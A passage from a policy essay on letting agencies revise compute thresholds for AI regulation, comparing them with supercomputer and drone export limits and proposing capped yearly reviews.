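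An agency with discretion can respond to surprises, and the chip rule shows that it can also tighten a threshold that a company has designed around. But officials hear most often from the companies they regulate. Every revision of the supercomputer threshold raised it, and both changes to the drone export threshold in 2026 loosened controls. Some of this loosening was justified, because restricting exports of something that foreign companies freely sell achieves little. GAO's finding about the Itanium servers shows why an agency should still check for itself claims that a product is freely available abroad.

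Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo, in comments to California's working group published by LawAI, identified three common objections to letting agencies update thresholds, namely that companies cannot plan, that officials may extend a law far beyond its purpose, and that state agencies may lack the expertise. Their remedies include reviews at predictable intervals, a named official body with enough staff and data, and a clause that states the law's purpose and limits future changes. They also wanted agencies to be able to make urgent changes between reviews.

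Limiting the size of each change would make revisions more predictable. Suppose an agency could move a threshold of 10^26 FLOP once a year, by at most a factor of three. A company planning a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would know that the next review could not bring it under the law, because the threshold could fall no lower than 3.3 × 10^25. For a threshold that triggers only light duties, a capped yearly review seems better than a fixed number or a formula. The agency could handle urgent cases with a power like the Commission's to designate individual models, which would leave the threshold unchanged for everyone else.

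Revising the threshold every year would probably do less to stop AI developers from designing just below it than it would to stop drone manufacturers. A drone model can sell for several years, so a manufacturer that shaves off a few grams to get under a weight limit risks the limit changing while the drone is still on sale. A leading AI model may be out of date within months, so its developer could earn most of the profit before the next review.
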